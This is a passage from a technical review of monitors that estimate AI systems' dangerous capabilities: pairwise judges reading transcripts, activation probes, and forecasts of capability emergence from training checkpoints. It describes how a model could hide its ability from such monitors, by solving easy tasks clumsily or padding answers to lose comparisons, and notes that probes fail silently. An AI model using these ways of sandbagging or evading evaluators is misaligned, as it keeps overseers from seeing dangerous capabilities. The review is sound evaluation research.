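The main significance test also accounted for the uncertainty in each method's predictions. The researchers left out one reference model at a time, predicted its ability from the others, and used the size of the errors to draw a probability curve around each prediction. Pairwise judging put about twice as much probability on the true value as the baseline did. None of the other three methods did significantly better than the baseline overall by this measure, although embeddings and absolute scoring had significantly lower squared errors. Within individual subjects, pairwise judging's advantage was significant only in coding and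 cybersecurity, where models work through a task in many steps and their transcripts contain more to compare.

The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores progress. By the paper's estimates of overall ability, the average cybersecurity level was −0.02 in early 2025, 0.65 in late 2025 and 1.52 in early 2026. A straight line through the first two averages predicts 1.31 for the third. Predicting that value for every early-2026 model reduces the squared error from 0.85 to 0.13, a factor of about six. Pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of about eight for the same models. The two factors are not strictly comparable, because the judge predicted ability on the hard tasks alone, but they suggest that the straight line would have achieved much of the judge's improvement over the baseline in cybersecurity.

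A trend line can't replace the judge, though. In maths the same extrapolation predicts 2.1 for early 2026, while the models averaged about 1.4. It also assigns one value to every model in a half-year, so it can't identify an exceptional one. A fairer test would measure whether the judge improves on the trend and whether it orders the models within each group correctly.

Earlier half-years gave mixed results. The researchers ran the test in science and maths on five target periods each, from early 2024 to early 2026. Pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of these ten cases: maths in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024. In two of the four, its error matched the baseline's to two decimal places, as happens when the method discards nearly all its comparisons. The early-2026 maths failure is part of the main test, where the favourable average for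 late 2025 hides it.

### What the judges were responding to

A sample question from the paper, about the possible energies of a simple quantum system, gives some idea of what sways a judge. A weak model, gpt-oss-20b, answered correctly by citing a standard result, while a stronger one, GLM-5.2, gave a derivation. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first and praised its rigour, while absolute scoring gave both answers a 6. But the derivation gave a sum of squares as 1 instead of 2, and the judge missed this error every time, rewarding the presence of a proof without checking whether it was right.

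Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, identified a cruder cue. They used pairwise judging to rank between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks. On four of the five, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were ordered differently than in a ranking by accuracy. The ranking remained informative even when both answers in every pair were right or both were wrong. Part of the reason was what they call echo, where a model continues past its final answer and repeats itself. Weaker models echo more, so a judge that penalizes echo tends to favour the stronger model. Such a cue may work well among weak models but disappear at the level where a developer needs it, once every model stops after its final answer.

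To find out which parts of a transcript mattered, the half-year study removed one kind of content at a time and judged the pairs again. It used a smaller sample of 40 tasks per subject, so the starting errors differ slightly from those in the table above.

| Squared error of pairwise judging | Full transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
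| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | none to remove |
| Maths | 0.31 | 0.51 | none to remove |

In cybersecurity, removing either the reasoning or the tool calls roughly halved the judge's advantage over the baseline. In coding, tool calls also make up about half of each transcript, but removing them made no difference. One explanation is that the commands in an attack show which weaknesses the model thought of trying, while in coding the reasoning already covers what the tools do. Removing the model's ordinary messages had no significant effect in any subject, and neither did removing the reasoning in maths.

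The end of an attack was the most informative part. When the judge saw only a third of each cybersecurity transcript, it beat the baseline with the last third but not with the first or middle third. A monitor that drops the end of long transcripts to save money would lose the best evidence.

These figures matter for any source that lacks one of the channels. Some companies hide their models' reasoning, and human experts leave commands but seldom record their thoughts as they work. A judge calibrated on full transcripts would probably do worse if given only commands.

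### The first reasoning models

In early 2025, five of the eight maths targets were reasoning models, but the judge and reference models all dated from late 2024, before reasoning models entered the study. The squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary targets and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. Every prediction for the reasoning models was too low, by 2.1 to 3.0 units.

The judge did worse on these five than it would have by ignoring them. The baseline's mean error over all eight targets was 3.41, or 27.3 in total, so its mean error on the five can't have exceeded 27.3/5, or about 5.5. Because the judge's errors were larger and all in one direction, it must have placed the reasoning models, on average, below the average model of late 2024, although they were much better at maths than any reference model.

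The researchers tested whether the unfamiliar reasoning text had misled the judge. Hiding that text roughly halved the error, to 3.37, but with only five models the reduction was not statistically significant. Even if the reduction is real, the remaining error is far above 0.24. They conclude that reasoning models changed the relationship between how a transcript looks and how capable the model that wrote it is.

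This could happen because the judge learned what a difference in ability looks like from pairs of ordinary models, in which the stronger model presumably wrote the cleaner solution. A reasoning model's transcript contains expressions of doubt, backtracking and repeated attempts, which would be signs of trouble in an ordinary model. If the reasoning is hidden, the judge sees only a short correct answer much like any other model's, and the method then relies on its starting guess, the average of the older models.

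Predictions from simple features were much further off, with a squared error of 578 in maths, or a typical miss of 24 units on a scale where all the study's models lie between about −5 and 2. This was probably because the transcripts were far outside the range the regression was trained on. A tester would see at once that these predictions were wrong, but the pairwise judge's predictions looked ordinary, so a tester who didn't know the correct values would have had no reason to doubt them. A developer could run both methods and treat an absurd value from the simple features as a sign that the new model's transcripts are outside the range on which the judge was calibrated.

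Once the reference group included reasoning models, the maths error fell to 0.27 for the targets of late 2025. Even in early 2025, pairwise judging in science had a lower error than the baseline, 0.65 compared with 1.16. But the models that the maths judge underrated were the first of their kind, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch. Their skill rose suddenly and they worked in a new way, which violates the assumption that surrogates and targets leave the same kind of evidence.

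### How far the predictions carry

Greater capability alone did not seem to make pairwise judging less accurate. The researchers compared each target's error with how far the target exceeded the strongest reference model. They found no trend for pairwise judging in any subject, while the other methods' errors grew with the gap. This supports the idea that a monitor need not get worse as models get better, but the range of gaps was small. In cybersecurity, the strongest model of early 2026 was only about 0.8 units above the strongest of late 2025, a much smaller jump than those the maths judge missed.

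Predictions were less accurate when the reference models were further in time from the models being predicted. In science, pairwise judging predicted the early-2026 models with an error of 0.25 from references one half-year older, 0.47 from references two half-years older, and 10.39 from the 2023 models. The researchers then fixed the references and predicted both older and newer targets. The error was 0.14 for targets one half-year away and 0.59 for targets two half-years away, with no significant difference between older and newer targets. The judge had trouble with models unlike its references, whether stronger or weaker. Developers who rely on such a judge therefore have to recalibrate it with every generation.

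Most of the models in the study have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The most dangerous models will probably come from companies that keep both the weights and the reasoning private. In coding, the researchers tested six private models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with the reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, which is encouraging, but that baseline was the average of older open-weight models, a very low bar for Sol. The researchers did not run this test in cybersecurity, where hiding the reasoning raises the error more than threefold.

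The judges also seem to detect general ability more than skill in one subject. Comparisons of coding transcripts predicted cybersecurity ability with an error of 0.33, close to the 0.26 from cybersecurity transcripts. Comparisons of cybersecurity transcripts predicted coding ability about as well. Maths and science transcripts predicted neither ability well. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reports a related pattern in tools that read a coding agent's work and predict whether it will fail. The tools' predictions largely reproduced the overall ranking of the models, and reading the run added nothing measurable beyond that ranking and the difficulty of the task.

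This could let a developer use a judge to estimate hacking ability from harmless programming work, which is plentiful and gives a model less reason to hide anything. But the judge would probably miss a model with one unusual skill, such as one that is mediocre at programming but heavily trained on exploits. It would also raise false alarms about a strong general model whose developer has removed a dangerous skill.

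Reading more transcripts doesn't reliably reduce the judge's error. In maths for early 2026, the error grew as the judge read more tasks, because each one repeated the same bias. The result also weakened under a stricter definition of "easy", which limited the judge to tasks that every reference and target model had solved. The error rose from 19% to 40% of the baseline's in cybersecurity, and exceeded the baseline's in science. Strong models' correct answers seem to look most distinctive on tasks that weak models fail, so a test that every model passes keeps less of the signal than the main results suggest.

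*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison of every pair of models with a knockout tournament that uses increasingly detailed checklists. With eight models, the tournament needs about 12 calls to a judge per task instead of 28, and its rankings correlate at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from comparing every pair. But Chen and colleagues checked the tournament only against other verdicts from a judge, so if the judge is biased, this agreement doesn't show that the rankings are accurate. The half-year study provides stronger evidence because its answer key comes from tasks that the judge never saw.

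### From an error on a scale to a missed threshold

The study reports no hit rate or false-alarm rate for any level of capability. These rates can be roughly estimated if the errors in cybersecurity are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.51, the square root of 0.26. With the cutoff at the threshold, the monitor would flag a model 0.25 units above the threshold 69% of the time. It would flag a model 95% of the time only if the model were at least 0.84 units above. The average level in cybersecurity rose by about that much between late 2025 and early 2026, so the developer would get a reliable alarm about half a year late.

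Lowering the cutoff by 0.84 gives a 95% chance of catching a model exactly at the threshold, but also flags about three-quarters of models half a unit below it. That false-alarm rate could be acceptable for an early warning that leads to a more expensive test, but not for a final verdict. The calculation doesn't account for a shift like the one in early 2025, which would make either cutoff fail.

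The existing data could yield a small, direct count of how many above-threshold models a monitor catches. If the cybersecurity threshold is set at θ = 1.4, then by the paper's estimates of overall ability, none of the eight models from late 2025 reaches it and six of the eight from early 2026 do. A monitor calibrated only on the first group could be tested on those six positives, and if it caught all of them, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity would be 0.61. The labels are also uncertain, because GLM-5.1 is the only one of the eight newer models whose 95% interval lies entirely on one side of 1.4. The tester would need more models, or more hard tasks for each model, to get an informative count.

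The level the tester picks also has to correspond to a danger. Capture-the-flag challenges can't establish that link because they test skills in isolation. Relative judgements alone can't establish it either. Remeli and Hardt note that a ranking can't show whether the best model is any good at the task.

The targets also had no known reason to hide their ability. A model hiding its ability from this kind of judge would not have to fail any tasks. It could solve the easy ones correctly but clumsily, and its maximum scores would not reveal this. Remeli and Hardt leave open how well pairwise judging works against a model optimised to win comparisons, and losing them on purpose may be easier. In their trial on 500 pairs of answers, adding repetition to the end of one answer reduced the judge's rate of preferring it from 65% to 29%, although its correctness had not changed.

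If one unit of θ is worth 0.8 in log-odds, as in the earlier example, a drop of that size would lower the estimated ability by 1.9 units, enough to hide two half-years of progress in cybersecurity. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so the figure is only illustrative. A tester could measure the effect directly by telling a strong model to solve easy challenges the way a weak one would, then running the judge again. Pairwise judging cost the researchers between $55 and $105 for each half-year of models, so such a trial would be cheap.

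## Monitors that read internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its transcripts, so deliberately clumsy work may be less likely to mislead it. However, a probe fitted to a weaker model usually won't work on a stronger one, because the two models' activations are arranged differently.

### How a probe works and why it fits one model

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, give the formula

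*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)).

If *h* is (2, −1), the weights *w* are (1.5, 0.5) and *b* is −1, then the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. To fit the probe, a researcher collects activations with known labels, such as "right answer" and "wrong answer", and finds the *w* and *b* that best reproduce the labels, without changing the model.

A probe's weights depend on the order and meaning of the numbers in *h*. Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer and Qwen2.5-3B produces 2,048, so a probe for one cannot run on the other. Even when two models produce lists of the same length, nothing in training makes the seventh number mean the same thing in both. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested moving probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which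 have the same number of layers and lists of the same length. On trivia questions, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.97 on their original models to 0.48 after the move, slightly worse than guessing.

Probes transfer more easily between closely related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on base models from four families and found similar accuracy on two successors of each, although further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35°. Two directions 35° apart are still similar, with a cosine of 0.82, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Smaller changes to a model matter even less. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), storing a model's weights less precisely changed the AUROC of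 a frozen probe by a median of only 0.002. A probe might therefore keep working from one checkpoint to the next, but the first dangerous model may be a new one trained from scratch.

A tester can move a probe from weaker to stronger cases in three ways: by giving the same model harder tasks, by having the original model read a stronger model's text, or by applying the probe to the stronger model's own activations.

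### Harder tasks in the same model

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would finally choose, using only part of its reasoning. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test, and then applied them to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA-Diamond, and the probe for GPT-OSS 120B was right 51% of the time on GPQA-Diamond.

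These were attention probes, which learn which tokens to weight most heavily. A plain linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 scored only 32% on MMLU-Redux. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, which suggests that the successful probes were reading an answer already present in the activations rather than computing it.

The drop of 20 points does not show that the probe became worse at reading the model, because its accuracy is averaged over the whole course of the reasoning, and on hard questions the model often settles on an answer late. When Boppana and colleagues forced the models to answer early on GPQA-Diamond, the earliest answers also matched the final ones at a rate close to chance. A probe trained on many GPQA questions would show how much information about the final answer the activations held, but the researchers' further training used only 19 questions and changed almost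 nothing. On the harder test, the probe's confidence stayed close to its actual accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 but was too high for GPT-OSS.

A change in the kind of task can matter more than a change in difficulty. In *ACTMAP*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) trained detectors to predict whether a model's answer was right. Detectors trained on one set of trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.84 on another. Those trained on both trivia sets had 0.62 on maths problems and 0.51 on summaries of news articles. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes to spot invented names, dates and citations, and these did better on maths, with an AUROC of about 0.85 at telling right from wrong solutions. The models in their study wrote out their solutions, while those in the *ACTMAP* study gave only a short answer, which may explain some of the difference.

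Research has not settled how well training on easy examples carries over to hard tasks either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), which used linear probes among other methods, found that models trained on easy examples did surprisingly well on hard ones. But on reasoning questions, when the examples were placed in the prompt, performance on hard questions fell as the difficulty gap between the examples and the test questions grew. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes the question as still under debate.

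### Another model's text

Mismatched coordinates are not a problem if the original model reads the new model's text, because the probe then reads activations from the model it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search labelled the names, dates and citations in them as supported or not. They trained a probe for each model, along with small additions to the model's weights, and ran each probe and its model on text from the other four.

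On text from other models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own text. But every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that text from a larger model includes correct facts that the smaller model reading it hasn't learned, so the smaller model can't recognise them as true.

This ignorance causes false alarms in hallucination detection, but it could cause misses in capability detection, because the reader is most likely to lack the skill that makes the target dangerous. A weak model might mistake an expert exploit for an odd request that does nothing. A tester can reduce this problem by using the strongest available model as the reader. Probes on larger models did better in the study, although they also had more trainable parameters.

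Even on their own models' text, these probes caught only about 70% of invented details at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Some of the apparent mistakes may have come from the labels, since a human checker agreed with the automatic labels in only 84% of 50 cases. Like a judge that reads transcripts, a probe used this way also has no access to anything the new model leaves out of its text, including hidden reasoning.

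### Another model's activations

Dardini and Calegari designed ActMap so that one detector could run on models of different sizes. It records the activations at every layer for every token of an answer, then condenses them into a grid of 12 × 32 × 128 numbers. A classifier uses this grid to predict whether the answer is right. The grid has the same shape for Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters, 36 layers) and Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters, 64 layers).

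| Detector trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 0.517 |
| Two models from different companies | A third | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 0.868 |

The last row shows that the larger model's activations contained plenty of information about whether its answers were right. The detector from the smaller model couldn't use it, even though the two models are from the same family and split text into the same tokens. Each column of the grid averages a fixed block of neighbouring numbers in *h*, and those blocks presumably mean different things in the two models.

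If a developer allowed 10% false alarms, a detector no better than chance would catch only about 10% of the cases it was meant to find. Dardini and Calegari warn that a monitor that reads internal activations degrades silently and that each new deployment needs its own labelled examples, which a developer does not have at a dangerous threshold.

### Describing activations by their distance from shared examples

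Bakker and Louizos avoid the mismatch with a four-step method that describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors.

1. Choose the anchors, such as 300 trivia questions, and run both models on them. The anchors need no labels.
2. For each new example, join the activations from all layers into one long list. Measure the angle between this list and the list for each anchor, which gives 300 angles whatever the size of the model.
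3. Train a probe on the first model's angles, using labelled examples.
4. Freeze the probe and apply it to the second model's angles.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and there are two anchors. Model B's activations are the same as model A's, but rotated by 90°.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New answer | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
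| Angle from anchor 1 | 37° | 37° |
| Angle from anchor 2 | 53° | 53° |

Suppose correct answers in model A usually have a larger first number than second. An ordinary probe subtracts the second number from the first. For the new answer, this gives 0.2 in model A, so the probe labels the answer correct. In model B the same subtraction gives −1.4, so the probe labels the same answer incorrect. An anchored probe learns that correct answers lie closer to anchor 1 than to anchor 2. The new answer is 37° from anchor 1 and 53° from anchor 2 in both models, so the anchored probe labels it correct both times.

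The activations of real models are not exact rotations of each other. If a third model placed the new answer 60° from anchor 1 and 30° from anchor 2, the anchored probe would mislabel it, and nothing would indicate the error. The method therefore depends on how similarly two models arrange the same examples.

For the Llama and Mistral pair, anchors raised the average AUROC on trivia from 0.48 to 0.94. The wider tests used six models for trivia and unsafe text, and four for maths. For each target, the researchers chose the probe that did best on the other models, without using labels from the target.

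| AUROC of anchored probes | On the same model | On another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option in trivia | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe text, BeaverTails prompts | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe text, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Correct solution in maths | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The losses look larger at a cutoff that a developer might use. With 10% false alarms, moving the probe to another model reduced the share of unsafe BeaverTails responses it caught from 82% to 64%, and the share on Toxic-chat from 66% to 53%. A developer would need labelled negatives from the new model to set the cutoff at exactly 10% false alarms, as these figures assume. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a cutoff set on one dataset did not carry over to another, even where the ranking remained good.

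### From a small model to a large one

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether a probe trained on a small model works on a larger one, which is the direction that matters most for a dangerous capability. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.95 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.96 for a probe trained on the larger model. When a probe trained on the larger model was applied to the smaller one, the AUROC was 0.51. They suggest that the features a small model uses remain informative in a large one, while a probe from the large model relies on distinctions that the small one lacks or represents differently.

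This result may differ from ActMap's failure between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B because the two studies used different tasks as well as different coordinates. The Llama probe had to find the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A strong model usually chooses that option, so a probe that only detected the model's choice would do well. Consistent with this explanation, transfer into a model closely tracked that model's accuracy across the trivia tests. ActMap had to distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and detecting its choice would not be enough to do that.

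The maths test is closer to ActMap's question. The anchors worked there among the four original models, but on GPT-OSS-20B the transferred probe had an AUROC of only 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself had about 0.79, so the model's activations did contain the relevant information. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks. This may have contributed to the poor transfer, although Bakker and Louizos could not separate it from other differences.

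The anchors may give a tester some warning of such failures. When the researchers changed both the model and the dataset, transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat gave an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.80 in the opposite direction. Toxic-chat examples were also further from their nearest BeaverTails anchors. If a new model's examples were far from every anchor, that would be a reason to distrust the probe, but Bakker and Louizos leave developing and testing a way to predict failure to future work.

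### From right answers to dangerous capability

The probes in these four studies detect answers, errors, invented details or unsafe text, but none detects whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill. A developer could try to detect this by running a correctness probe on many hacking tasks and averaging its predictions to estimate the model's success rate.

That estimate would be circular with a detector like ActMap, which was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Its probabilities are correct only for a model that is right half the time, and correcting them for any other success rate requires knowing that rate, which is what the developer wanted to estimate. For example, Mistral-7B was right on only 7% of maths tasks, so a probability of 0.5 for one of its answers would be corrected to 0.07. When Dardini and Calegari restored the natural proportions of right and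 wrong answers in the sets where accuracy was lowest, the average gap between predicted and actual correctness was between 0.15 and 0.24.

A correctness probe may also measure the difficulty of the question more than the model's skill. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from the activations of the first output token, before the model had generated most of the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the comparison included question difficulty, although they could still distinguish between two answers to the same question. A probe that mainly recognises hard questions could give similar predictions for a weak model and a strong one.

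Some probes come closer to measuring capability itself. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined a version of Llama-2 that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On easy questions, probes recovered the correct answers from this version as accurately as from the original. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data for safety. It found that Evo 2's internal representations could still be used to predict, with some success, how mutations affect a virus and how virulent the virus is.

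Predicting virulence is a potentially dangerous skill, so this is evidence about capability as well as errors. But the researchers used the probe to draw out the skill, using labelled examples they supplied, and not to judge whether the model had reached a threshold. Such probes could help testers label models more accurately by revealing abilities that ordinary questions miss.

A probe trained to judge directly whether a model is above the threshold would need to treat each model as a single case. Suppose a tester has five models above a threshold and five below, with 1,000 transcripts from each. The probe would have 10,000 examples but only ten independent labels, and it could get all of them right by learning to recognise the individual models. The tester would have to train it on some of the models and test it on the rest. This precaution can matter a great deal. ActMap was trained on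 thousands of answers from two models, and its AUROC on a third was 0.51, close to chance.

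## Past training checkpoints and the arrival of a capability

Checkpoints from a single training run make it harder for a monitor to succeed by recognising individual models. If the finished model can write a working exploit and its earliest checkpoints can't, the tester has positive and negative examples with the same architecture, the same developer and much of the same training data. A probe is also more likely to work on both the finished model and the early checkpoints.

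Earlier and later checkpoints are an imperfect match because they also differ in everything else the model has learned in between. A monitor that only detected fluent writing would flag every late checkpoint and no early one, and would therefore appear to detect exploit-writing. The fairest comparison is between the last checkpoint without the capability and the first one with it, so the tester has to find out when the capability arrived.

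### Dating the arrival

An emergence event is the first point in training at which a capability passes a fixed criterion. The lead time is the amount of training between a monitor's alarm and that event. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, scores monitors on records of training runs. The monitor goes through each record in order and may raise one alarm. An alarm before the event receives its lead time as a score, an alarm after it scores zero, and no alarm counts as a miss. If the capability never arrives, any alarm counts as false.

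The criterion should be an absolute level. Some researchers have used a share of the run's own maximum, such as 50%, which works on any scale, but later training can raise the maximum and so move the event. *How2Everything* (2026) gives scores on a test of how-to procedures for OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model scored 1.59 at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. It had reached half of that, about 0.80, by step 380,000. The next stage, midtraining, raised the score to 6.39. Half of the new maximum is 3.2, so the event moves to some point after step 1,907,359, although the earlier checkpoints have not changed.

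A threshold set as a share of a run's maximum score also marks an event in a run that never learns the skill, because even random noise has a maximum. Howe tried this kind of rule twice and it failed both times, once because of a single outlying score late in training. Howe then switched to fixed levels. In the main experiments, the score had to pass the level in two evaluations in a row, so one lucky result could not count as an event.

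When a capability grows gradually, the date of its arrival depends on which fixed level the tester chooses. On the how-to test, the larger OLMo-2 7B passed a score of 5 between steps 93,000 and 187,000, and a score of 10 between steps 743,000 and 928,646. For a dangerous capability, the tester should choose the level before looking at the scores, according to the harm it would allow.

### Many checkpoints, one event

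Outside researchers can study checkpoints from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Each Pythia run has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. For OLMo-2 1B, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers of the newer Olmo 3 released all their intermediate checkpoints, so testers can also examine checkpoints from within stages such as midtraining, where OLMo-2 1B's how-to score jumped.

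Counting each checkpoint as a separate test case can overstate the sample size. Suppose a capability arrives at step 72,000 of a Pythia run, so that 72 checkpoints have it and 82 do not. If a monitor flags all 72, the formula for independent positives gives a 95% lower bound of 0.96 on its sensitivity. But the 72 checkpoints are versions of one model, and a monitor that flags one of them will probably flag the next for the same reason. The tester has seen the capability arrive only once, which is one independent positive, and the lower bound for one positive is 0.05.

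A single training run is also too little to test a forecast of when a capability will arrive. Thousands of measurable quantities change during training, and some will, by coincidence, change shortly before the capability arrives. To find out whether one of them is a real warning sign, the tester needs several runs in which the capability arrives at different times, to check whether the quantity changes earlier when the capability arrives earlier.

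A meaningless signal has a 1/*n*! chance of putting *n* runs in the right order, which is 1/2 for two runs and 1/120 for five. If a tester tries 100 independent meaningless signals on five runs, there is a 57% chance that at least one orders them perfectly. With ten runs, that chance falls to about 1 in 36,000.

Tracking several capabilities in one training run gives a tester more events, but the events are not independent. If a tester dates the arrival of 40 hacking skills, and the monitor's results on them have a correlation of 0.5, the correction for related test questions divides 40 by 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, which leaves the equivalent of about two independent cases.

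### Different dates under the same recipe

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia collection. Five small model sizes now have ten runs each that differ only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting weights, among other things.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues dated the arrival of simple skills in ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model read the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. The researchers counted the skill as having arrived at the first checkpoint where 9 was the model's most likely next token. They found this checkpoint by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints that could contain it, which takes about eight tests instead of 154.

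All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although runs of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability that a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so the sudden arrival was not just an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring.

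This variation gives testers the repeated events they need. It also gives them natural negatives, because some runs never acquire a capability that others with the same recipe do. A monitor that flags only the successful runs can't be relying on the model's size, its data or its time in training. Some failed runs may have stopped too early, though, and Howe points out that an alarm is legitimate in a run that would have learned the skill with more training.

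Because of this variation, a developer who trains a large model only once could draw the wrong conclusion about what a model of that size can learn. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random weights, and trained it again on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 copies split into two groups. One stayed near 0% accuracy because it never learned to answer in the required format, and the other reached at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The split was also visible in the models' loss, a continuous measure of prediction error.

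Even within one training run, the date a capability arrives depends on which examples the tester uses. Baherwani and colleagues found that models began to solve different examples of the same task at different times. All ten of the 410-million-parameter runs solved the counting example, but only seven could copy every sequence in a larger set. A tester should therefore define a capability's arrival by a pass rate on many examples.

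When a capability appears to arrive also depends on how it is elicited. Attention heads are the components of a model that fetch information from earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before an event and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had much of what the task required and mainly lacked the right pattern of attention. An attacker with access to a model's weights might be able to supply the missing piece of a dangerous capability with a little extra training, so the capability could be within reach before any prompting test detects it.

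### Induction and the part that forms first

The capability in Howe's forecasts is induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Orla Fenn" appears in a story and "Orla" appears again later, a model capable of induction will predict "Fenn" next, even if the name was not in its training data. Two kinds of attention head work together to do this.

1. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. The position of "Fenn" then carries the information that "Orla" preceded it.
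2. At the second "Orla", an induction head searches for a position that "Orla" preceded. It finds "Fenn" and makes that token more likely as the next one.

An induction head of this kind needs the previous-token head's output, so the previous-token head has to form first. The previous-token head is therefore a precursor, an internal sign that the capability may follow. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes earlier research on 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at learning from its context after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed at the same time.

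### Forecasting induction from its precursor

Howe trained 30 two-layer models, which differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The capability counted as having arrived when the copy advantage was at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. Copy advantage measures how much a repetition helps the model predict the next token, and 2 nats means the correct token becomes about 7.4 times as probable. The alarm went off when the score for a previous-token head in the first layer reached 0.10.

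Induction arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms came in almost the same order as the arrivals, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 is a perfect match. The alarms preceded the arrivals by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to the arrival.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight. The loss alarm had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps after the capability arrived. A high correlation does not show that a monitor gives useful warning, because a signal that detects the capability only as it arrives can still rank the runs correctly. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

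A constant guess is another useful comparison. Arrival times spanned 1,750 steps, so someone who knew the range could predict step 6,525 for every run and never be wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a much narrower forecast interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In all 15 of the other runs, induction arrived within that 300-step interval.

Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly, and ran two blind tests on newly trained models, scoring them once. In the first test, the models were wider and the language had fewer repetitions, and all ten arrivals fell inside the forecast interval. In the second, which used a new artificial language, nine of the ten arrivals did. These are good results for a rule that Howe did not adjust, but the 95% lower bounds on its success rate are 0.74 and 0.61 respectively, so it could still fail often.

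### Runs in which the capability cannot arrive

Testing a monitor also requires negatives, so Howe designed 15 training runs in which the capability can't form. Ten used the same artificial language without the repeated passages, so the models had nothing from which to learn induction. The other five used models with a single layer, which can't combine the two kinds of head. The monitor raised no alarm on any of the 15 runs.

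The result was less impressive than it sounds, because the ten runs without repetition were easy negatives, just as small, old models are for a capability monitor. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in these runs, which would have made them a demanding test. It did not form, because each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so a model could predict the next token from the current one without looking further back.

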